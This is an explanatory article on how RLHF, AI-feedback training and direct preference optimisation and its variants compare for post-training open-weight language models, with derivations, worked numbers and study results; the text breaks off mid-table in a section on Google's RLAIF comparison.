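# How AI feedback and direct preference optimisation compare with RLHF in training open-weight language models

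## What is RLHF, and what do its alternatives change?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which answer is better. It is part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining. In pretraining, the long first phase, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Two families of alternatives have since spread, especially among developers who let anyone download their models. One uses another AI model, rather than people, to judge the answers. The other began with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the judgements without reinforcement learning.

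A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama 3.1 model, gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

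In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used RLHF to train software agents to play Atari games, asking people to choose between short clips of play. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, first for narrow tasks such as summarising. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train models to follow a wide range of instructions.

### The pipeline, as OpenAI built it for InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version of RLHF that became standard. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 pretrained model, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human feedback. Most of the prompts came from customers using a test page for OpenAI's models.

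For **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The model still learned to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but now on examples of questions with answers. SFT is limited because somebody has to write the good answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to imitate, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

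**Preference pairs.** The next step therefore collects comparisons. For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, most of them from the SFT models. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 preference pairs, each made of a prompt, a better answer (chosen) and a worse one (rejected). The labels are noisy. Two contractors labelling the same pair agreed 72.6% of the time, and the team had most comparisons labelled only once to save money.

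Reinforcement learning generates far more answers than forty contractors can score, so the team trained a reward model to score them. They took a 6-billion-parameter SFT model and replaced its last layer, which turns internal activity into words, with one that outputs a single number. Training on the pairs pushed that number up for chosen answers and down for rejected ones. In a test with the contractors split into five groups, reward models picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for contractors whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% of the time for the others. That is close to how often the contractors agreed with each other, so there was probably little left to gain from this kind of label.

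**Reinforcement learning.** In this stage, the language model becomes the policy, reinforcement learning's term for whatever chooses the actions. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 further prompts for this, and no human labelled the answers.

The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, but mixing some pretraining text into the updates reversed most of the decline.

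### From preferences to a score

The link between "people preferred this one" and a numerical score is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and the left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂. The score, or reward, of answer y to prompt x is r(x, y), and exp is the exponential function. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one leads by 1 point, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance, and a 2-point lead raises this to 88%.

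Developers train the reward model to give scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). This is about 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so training adjusts the model most on the pairs it ranks wrongly.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' own written answers averaged 0. The formula also makes the strong assumption that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality. If half the judges like short answers and half like long ones, the model treats their disagreement as noise around one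 average taste.

### The objective, and why it contains a penalty

Once a reward model exists, the obvious plan is to train the policy for the highest score. RLHF adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

The policy π gives answer y to prompt x with probability π(y | x). E is the average over training prompts and the policy's answers to them. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model from which the policy started. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. For one prompt, it is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The objective averages both the KL and the reward over the prompts.

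The number β sets how large a penalty the policy gets for drifting from the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to give a certain answer. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so that answer loses 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points of reward. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from its starting point to get a higher score.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the reward model is accurate for answers like those it was trained on, and that the penalty keeps the policy close to such answers. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. Without it, a policy can learn to produce text that scores well but reads badly, because the reward alone doesn't distinguish such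 text from good answers.

### What PPO and GRPO do

The policy generates text by sampling discrete tokens. This sampling step can't be differentiated, so the objective can't be maximised by tracing the score back through the text to the policy's parameters. Reinforcement-learning algorithms instead sample answers from the policy, score them, and adjust the parameters to make the higher-scoring answers more probable.

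Reward scores need a baseline for comparison, because a score of 2 is good for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a value network, an additional language model trained alongside the policy to predict at every token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward that actually followed minus this prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep each step small, it tracks the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the policy wrote the answer. Once an update has pushed that ratio outside a narrow band around 1 in the intended direction, the token has no further effect on the parameters. By Lambert's count, this setup needs four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and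 the value network. Together they take a lot of memory, and the value network is hard to train well.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, does without the value network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group supplies the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

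If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on step size and usually the KL penalty.

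Both algorithms can use a reward from any source, including a reward model trained on human choices, an AI judge or a computer program. Saying that "the developers used GRPO instead of RLHF" therefore confuses the choice of algorithm with the source of the reward, because RLHF can use GRPO.

### Three choices behind the names

RLHF, RLAIF and DPO each combine several decisions about how to train a model. Most of the confusion in comparisons comes from treating each method as a single choice. Three of the decisions matter most.

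In RLHF, a particular group of people judges the model's answers. OpenAI's contractors, for example, were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions written by the researchers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model takes their place. Developers give it the prompt, two answers and instructions for comparing them, and it picks the better one. An early example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which the model judges by a written list of principles. The output is a preference pair in the same format as in RLHF, so the rest of the pipeline can stay the same. Some developers also skip the reward model and have the judge model score answers during training.

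A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by checking the answer, so it requires no preference judgements. In one of Lambert's examples, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and the program compares its final number with 77. In another, the model is asked for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the program runs the code against a few known values. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, although some developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests. Verifiable rewards are harder to exploit than a reward model, and many developers who use them for long training runs drop the KL penalty. They are of no use where a program cannot check the answer, such as when the task is to explain opportunity cost clearly.

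**How the policy is updated.** RLHF and RLAIF first fit a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it, while DPO needs only one stage. Rafailov and colleagues derived a loss on the preference pairs themselves from the KL-penalised objective. This loss falls when the policy's probability for the chosen answer, relative to the reference model's, rises by more than its relative probability for the rejected answer. DPO keeps the reference model and β but removes the separate reward model, the value network and the need to generate text during training, so it takes much less compute and is easier to get working.

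Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, collected beforehand from an earlier version of the policy or from other models. Online training uses answers that the current policy has just written. RLHF combines the two. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on a stored set of human comparisons, mostly of SFT answers, and then scored new answers from the policy during reinforcement learning. DPO in its original form has no separate reward model to score new answers, so it learns only from the stored pairs. In online DPO, the current policy writes two or more answers, a judge model or reward model picks the preferred one, and the DPO loss is used to update the policy.

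| Method | Who judges | Update | Answers that train the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People, through a reward model | Reinforcement learning | Current policy |
| RLAIF | AI model, directly or through a reward model | Reinforcement learning | Current policy |
| DPO, as first described | People | Direct loss | Fixed set |
| DPO on AI-labelled pairs | AI model | Direct loss | Fixed set |
| Online DPO | Usually an AI judge or reward model | Direct loss | Current policy |
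| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | A program | Reinforcement learning | Current policy |

The fourth row deserves the most attention. AI feedback is an answer to the first question and DPO is an answer to the second, so a developer can use both. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training now consist of AI judgements. UltraFeedback, the first well-known one, contains answers from a range of models, with ratings from a stronger model.

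This makes it hard to compare training methods by comparing finished models. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat with several rounds of RLHF on human comparisons, while Hugging Face trained Zephyr-Beta, the model that made DPO popular in late 2023, on UltraFeedback. Any gap between their scores could come from the judge, the update rule, the source of the answers or the pretrained model, since all four differ. Testing the update rule alone requires two models that differ only in that column of the table, the third. Even this is difficult, because moving from PPO to ordinary DPO also changes the fourth column, the source of the answers.

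### Open models and matched scale

Experiments of that kind depend on what developers publish. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and recipe. People often call both "open source", which is a good reason to avoid the phrase. In Lambert's table of reasoning models from 2025, which lists weights and data separately, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 have open weights but closed data, while the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 Think has both open. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano falls in between, with most of its data released. Outsiders can test an open-weight model as much as they like, but they cannot repeat its training with one ingredient changed. For that, they need a fully open model or a recipe of their own.

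Comparisons at matched scale use models with the same number of parameters. But many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time, so a fair match for it depends on whether one counts all its parameters or only those used for each token.

Models with the same number of parameters can also differ in training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report using 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train the 175-billion-parameter SFT model and 60 to train the reinforcement-learning model of the same size (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). Both figures are tiny compared with the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. But the reinforcement-learning model had about twelve times the fine-tuning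 compute of the SFT model, as well as tens of thousands of extra prompts and a reward model to learn from. The contractors preferred it to the SFT model of the same size, but this comparison doesn't show how well SFT would have done with the same compute.

Two versions of the same model can score very differently on benchmarks. The Allen Institute released its small OLMoE Instruct model in autumn 2024 and later followed it with a second version that had new post-training and most of the pretraining unchanged. Lambert reports that the average score on a set of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48, with no change in the number of parameters.

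## How does DPO work without a reward model?

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF. That objective has an exact solution, which gives one best policy for each reward function. Rafailov and colleagues inverted this relationship to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, which can then be used in place of a separate reward model.

### From the objective to the loss

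For a single prompt x, the RLHF objective is the average, over the answers the policy gives, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

Consider a second distribution, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normalising term Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r(x, y) and putting the result into the objective gives

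β log Z(x) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π*(· | x))

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose that the reference model gives three answers with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, that their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and that β is 0.1. The multipliers are then 1, 2.7 and 7.4, Z is about 2.8, and the best policy gives the answers with probabilities 18%, 29% and 53%. If β were 1, the best policy would stay close to the reference model, at 46%, 31% and 23%.

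For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which is far too many to add up. But the formula also expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Since Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, it cancels. With y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one,

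P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π*(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)))

This gives the probability of a human choice with no reward in it. The last step is to put the trainable policy π in place of the unknown π* and adjust its parameters until the observed choices are as probable as possible, which is also how developers fit a reward model. Let h⁺ = log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) be the log-ratio of the chosen answer, and h⁻ the same quantity for the rejected one. The DPO loss for one pair is

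−log σ(β(h⁺ − h⁻))

βh acts as the score of an answer, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. They also prove that restricting rewards to this form loses no generality. Reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, and every family of such functions includes one of the form β log(π/π_ref). DPO therefore does fit a reward model, built from the policy and the reference model.

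The DPO loss takes a few lines of code. For each pair of answers, it uses the log-probability of each answer under both the model being trained and the reference model. Each of these four values is a sum over the answer's tokens. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance, which Lambert says reduces peak memory by 50%.

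### What an update does to each answer

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(βh⁻ − βh⁺) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down with equal weight. That weight, σ(βh⁻ − βh⁺), starts at 0.5. It approaches 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected answer, and 0 when it is much higher for the chosen one. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weight, the model could degenerate.

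Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the log-ratios h⁺ and h⁻ are both 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training raises h⁺ to 2 and lowers h⁻ to −3, the policy becomes about 7 times as likely as the reference model to give the chosen answer and about one-twentieth as likely to give the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the margin between the implicit rewards is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.474.

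If the log-ratios are −2 and −7 instead, the margin is still 0.5 and the loss still 0.474, so this outcome is as good as the previous one by DPO's measure. But the chosen answer is now about seven times less likely than it was before training, and the rejected answer is about 1,100 times less likely.

### Likelihood displacement

A DPO update can make the chosen answer less likely, because raising its probability and lowering the rejected answer's probability both change the same parameters. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. A small step on one pair changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻. This is negative if the answers are so alike that their gradients point in nearly the same direction and g⁻ is somewhat longer than g⁺.

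*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect "likelihood displacement". The average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the preference loss. Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, long answers or interference between training examples. To rule these out, the researchers trained models to prefer one single-token answer to another. Each run used a single prompt, and the results were averaged over ten runs with different prompts. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely.

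The proposed explanation is based on how a language model picks a token. The model has a vector for each token and gives higher probabilities to tokens whose vectors line up with its current internal state. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, and what remains can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

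For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). To calculate it, they add up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each answer, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. Earlier work had suggested the number of edits separating the two texts as a warning sign, but it barely predicted these changes.

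Another experiment used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt, a judge model labelled refusals as better, and the model was then trained on the resulting pairs. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to favour another, and answers that complied with the request became more likely.

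Displacement is often harmless, such as when the probability goes to a paraphrase of the chosen answer. DPO's good record on general instruction-following suggests that this is common. Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics, where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to make mathematics and reasoning worse, and suggests displacement as a reason. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that in Pythia-410M, a small model, the lost probability went to outputs the model was already confident about, while the probability of already unlikely answers fell most steeply.

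One remedy is to choose the pairs more carefully. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal data with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Another is to add an SFT term, −λ log π(y⁺ | x), where λ sets its strength. This breaks the tie in the numerical example, because the term is 4λ higher when the chosen answer's log-ratio is −2 than when it is +2. In the refusal experiment, adding the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data led to a higher refusal rate.

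Other proposals change the loss itself. Lambert mentions Cal-DPO, which adjusts the optimisation, and AlphaPO, which changes the shape of the reward. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the original objective with a different measure of distance. The evidence for such fixes is uneven, and preventing displacement evidently doesn't guarantee a better model. When *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) tested Cal-DPO and DPO with an SFT term against its own method, both scored about half as much as plain DPO.

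### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy under several assumptions, none of which holds exactly in practice. The first is that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. ThePREFERENCE data must also be unlimited and include every answer the reference model might give. Finally, the policy must be able to represent π*, the reward model must be able to represent the true reward, and training must find the optimum in both cases.

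In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens with unlimited data when the reward model, the policy or both are too limited. They measured each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Policy can represent π* | Policy cannot represent π* |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can represent the true reward** | Equal | RLHF at least as good |
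| **Reward model cannot represent the true reward** | DPO at least as good | Either can be better |

RLHF has the advantage when only the policy model is limited in capacity, because it learns the correct reward and then looks for the best policy the model can represent. When only the reward model is limited, RLHF loses information that DPO would have used. Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT as a case where the two models clearly differ in capacity, since its reward model was far smaller than its largest policy.

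*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of how DPO can fail when the policy is limited. Answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making A more likely makes B less likely. It starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third. Suppose nearly all the preference pairs compare A with C. People usually prefer A, so DPO raises θ, and B, the best answer, becomes less likely.

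With β = 10, θ settles near 0.1. The probability of B falls from 33% to 30%, and the average reward from 2 to about 1.97. Reinforcement learning on the true reward would have moved θ below zero and raised the average. No label in the example is wrong, and the starting policy gives all three answers equally often. The average reward falls because DPO weights its errors by how often each comparison occurs in the data. When the policy cannot fit every comparison, their mix in the data determines which ones it gets wrong.

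Finite data cause a different problem. If a pair has only one label, the chosen answer has won every recorded comparison. The loss −log σ(β(h⁺ − h⁻)) then keeps falling as the margin h⁺ − h⁻ grows and has no minimum, so β no longer keeps the policy near the reference model. A separate reward model is also pushed towards extreme scores, but in RLHF the KL penalty still applies when the policy trains against those scores.

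Shi and colleagues also found that the two methods need different amounts of data. In a task they constructed, the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n samples, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model designed to look for a few relevant features reduces the error to roughly (k log d)/n. If 5 of 1,000 features matter, these errors are 1,000/n and about 35/n, ignoring constants. DPO cannot exploit the reward's simple structure in the same way because it learns the reward through the policy's probabilities, where that structure can disappear.

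The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of answers in the dataset, so it constrains other answers only indirectly, because probabilities must add up to 1. When the log-ratios are −2 and −7, both answers are less likely than under the reference model, and the loss does not determine which other answers become more likely. In RLHF, the policy would start to produce the answers that had become more likely, and the reward model and the KL penalty would act on them. Online DPO narrows this difference. Gopalan and colleagues cite a counterexample by Song and colleagues in which an implicit reward is close to the true one but the matching policy is far from the reference model.

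Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition, that the best RLHF policy must itself give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. It may not do so if the reference model gives the rejected answer a much higher probability. According to the formula for π*, training should add the difference in reward, divided by β, to the reference model's gap in log-probability (chosen minus rejected). If β is 0.1 and the chosen answer leads by 0.5 points of reward, that adds 5. If the reference model's gap was −8, the best policy has a gap of −3 and still makes the rejected answer about 20 times as likely as the chosen one.

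With Bradley–Terry preferences, unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, the DPO loss is also lowest at a gap of −3, so the two methods still share an optimum. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the methods then have fundamentally different objectives therefore seems too strong. But they are right that a low DPO loss doesn't mean the policy prefers the chosen answers. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

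Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, identify a related drawback. The DPO loss depends on the policy only through h⁺ − h⁻, which is zero whenever the policy matches the reference model. For almost any set of preferences, some other policy has a lower loss. DPO therefore changes the policy even on prompts where the reference model already answered in the ideal proportions. They prove that DPO cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference model does poorly without making it worse on the prompts where the reference model was already ideal.

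### What the main variants change

Dozens of variants alter the DPO loss to fix one or another of these faults. But Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that none of 20 losses significantly beat plain DPO at 1.5 billion parameters.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), by Azar and colleagues, addresses the margin that grows without limit. Its loss is

(h⁺ − h⁻ − 1/(2τ))²

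where τ plays the part of β. Training now aims for a fixed margin and corrects the policy if it overshoots. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a loss of zero, while DPO would keep pushing. IPO follows from the KL-penalised objective when the reward is the probability that an answer beats one from the reference model. This lies between 0 and 1 and cannot run off to infinity, and the derivation doesn't need the Bradley–Terry formula.

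*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO still controls only the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, not how far each one moves. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 also give a loss of zero, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO as well. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that even with an IPO loss of zero, the trained policy will still favour the rejected answer if the reference model favours it by more than the target margin.

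Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) removes the need for pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single answers with a label of good or bad, such as a thumbs-up from a user. If h is the answer's log-ratio, the loss is

λ_D · (1 − σ(β(h − z₀))) for a good answer

λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − h))) for a bad answer

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Computing it properly would require generating new answers from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead matches prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch and averages their log-ratios, replacing a negative average with zero. The idea of a reference point comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to one.

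The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. With ten bad answers for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues would set λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. DPO gives the largest weight to the pairs the model ranks most wrongly, but KTO's curve flattens at both ends, so an answer with a very low implicit reward and a "good" label has almost no effect. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but it also keeps the model from learning much from examples that are correctly labelled but difficult.

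Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), by Hong and colleagues, combines SFT and preference learning in one stage and needs no reference model. Let p be the geometric mean of the probabilities the policy gives to an answer's tokens. The loss is

−log p⁺ − λ log σ(log(p⁺/(1 − p⁺)) − log(p⁻/(1 − p⁻)))

The first term is SFT on the chosen answer, which directly counteracts displacement. The second compares the odds of the two answers. If p⁺ is 0.6 and p⁻ is 0.5, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the second term is about 0.51λ.

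Two further variants deal with length. DPO adds up log-ratios over tokens, so small changes accumulate in long answers. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 gives a 500-token answer a log-ratio of 5, but a 50-token answer only 0.5. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, n⁺ or n⁻:

−log σ(β(h⁺/n⁺ − h⁻/n⁻))

Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model. Because per-token log-ratios are small, it needs a much larger β than ordinary DPO to produce a similar margin.

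SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, normalises for length and drops the reference model as well:

−log σ((β/n⁺) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/n⁻) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ)

Meng and colleagues designed SimPO to close the gap between what DPO trains and how the model generates text. A model generates text from its own probabilities, without a reference model, so SimPO uses the average log-probability per token as the reward. The constant γ is the margin by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's. They recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5, and report that too large a margin makes the text worse. Without the division by length, their models drifted towards longer and poorer answers.

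SimPO drops the reference model, which saves memory but also removes the KL penalty. Meng and colleagues found that their policies stayed close to the starting model anyway. They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied preference data and the general robustness of language models. SimPO's loss doesn't enforce this closeness, so a developer who raises the learning rate or trains on narrower data has to check for drift separately.

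## Does AI feedback train models as well as human feedback?

A language model can replace human labellers at far lower cost, without changing the rest of the pipeline. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) calculated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that, at 2023 prices, comparing two summaries of a Reddit post cost $0.67 with Google Cloud's human annotation service and $0.06 with GPT-4, even though GPT-4 judged each pair twice. Lambert puts the 2026 price at $1 to more than $10 for a human comparison and less than a cent for an AI one. At those rates, the 340,000 pairs in UltraFeedback would cost at least $340,000 to label by hand and under $3,400 to label with a model.

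Few experiments change only the labels, so it is harder to tell whether the cheaper AI labels produce an equally good model. In the best-known experiment, from Google, AI labels did as well as human labels on two tasks and better on a third. Those tasks were narrow, though, and the evidence from open models is more mixed.

### How a language model labels a pair

Lee and colleagues gave the labelling model instructions, a text and two candidate answers numbered 1 and 2, followed by an unfinished line such as "Preferred Response=". They then took the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 1. The result is a soft label such as 0.6 to 0.4, which contains more information than a simple choice of one answer.

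Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position. When Lee and colleagues asked models to choose between two summaries, then swapped the order and asked again, the largest model they tried, PaLM 2 L, picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest, PaLM 2 XS, did so in 56% of cases, nearly always the second. The remedy is to ask in both orders and average the probabilities. If the model gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label for A is 0.6.

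For a soft label of 0.6, the reward model's loss is −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d), where d is A's score minus B's. This is lowest when d is about 0.4. If the label is instead a single human choice of A, the loss keeps falling as d grows.

Asking the model to reason first usually increases its agreement with human labels. The model explains which answer is better, the researchers add this explanation to the prompt, and the model then chooses. With detailed instructions and reasoning, PaLM 2 L agreed with the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, compared with 76.1% for a plain question. Adding worked examples often reduced agreement, and with detailed instructions and no reasoning, eight examples cut it from 77.4% to 69.8%. Human annotators agree with each other on 73–77% of pairs in the same dataset, but this comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, because Lee and colleagues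 tested it only on summary pairs where the human annotator had been confident. Agreement was lower for dialogue, at 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness with the best prompts.

### Constitutional AI

The term RLAIF comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained with human feedback only to be helpful. It answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its answers according to written principles, and rewrote them. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

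In the second phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one. For each pair, the team drew one of 16 principles at random to guide the choice. One principle was to choose the answer that a wise and polite person would be more likely to give.

The labelling model produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The team combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both, so people supplied about 43% of the labels in the experiment that gave RLAIF its name. Using the labelling model's probabilities as soft labels worked much better than using only its choices. When the model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and restricting them to between 40% and 60% gave the best results.

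At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers rated the resulting 52-billion-parameter models as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But these crowdworkers had been told to prefer answers that explained their objections over answers that dodged the question. Those who labelled the earlier training data had simply chosen the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded dodging. Some of the advantage may therefore come from clearer instructions and not from the AI judge. Too much training also had side effects, such as replies to hostile prompts that reassured the user that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

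### Google's direct comparison

Lee and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the effect of the labels. They had PaLM 2 L relabel the pairs in existing datasets of human comparisons, then trained one reward model on each set of labels. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, writing helpful dialogue replies and writing harmless ones. Every policy and reward model started from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of the three PaLM 2 sizes they used. They trained the policies with a version of REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. Three people then ranked each set of answers.

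| Comparison | Summarisation | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
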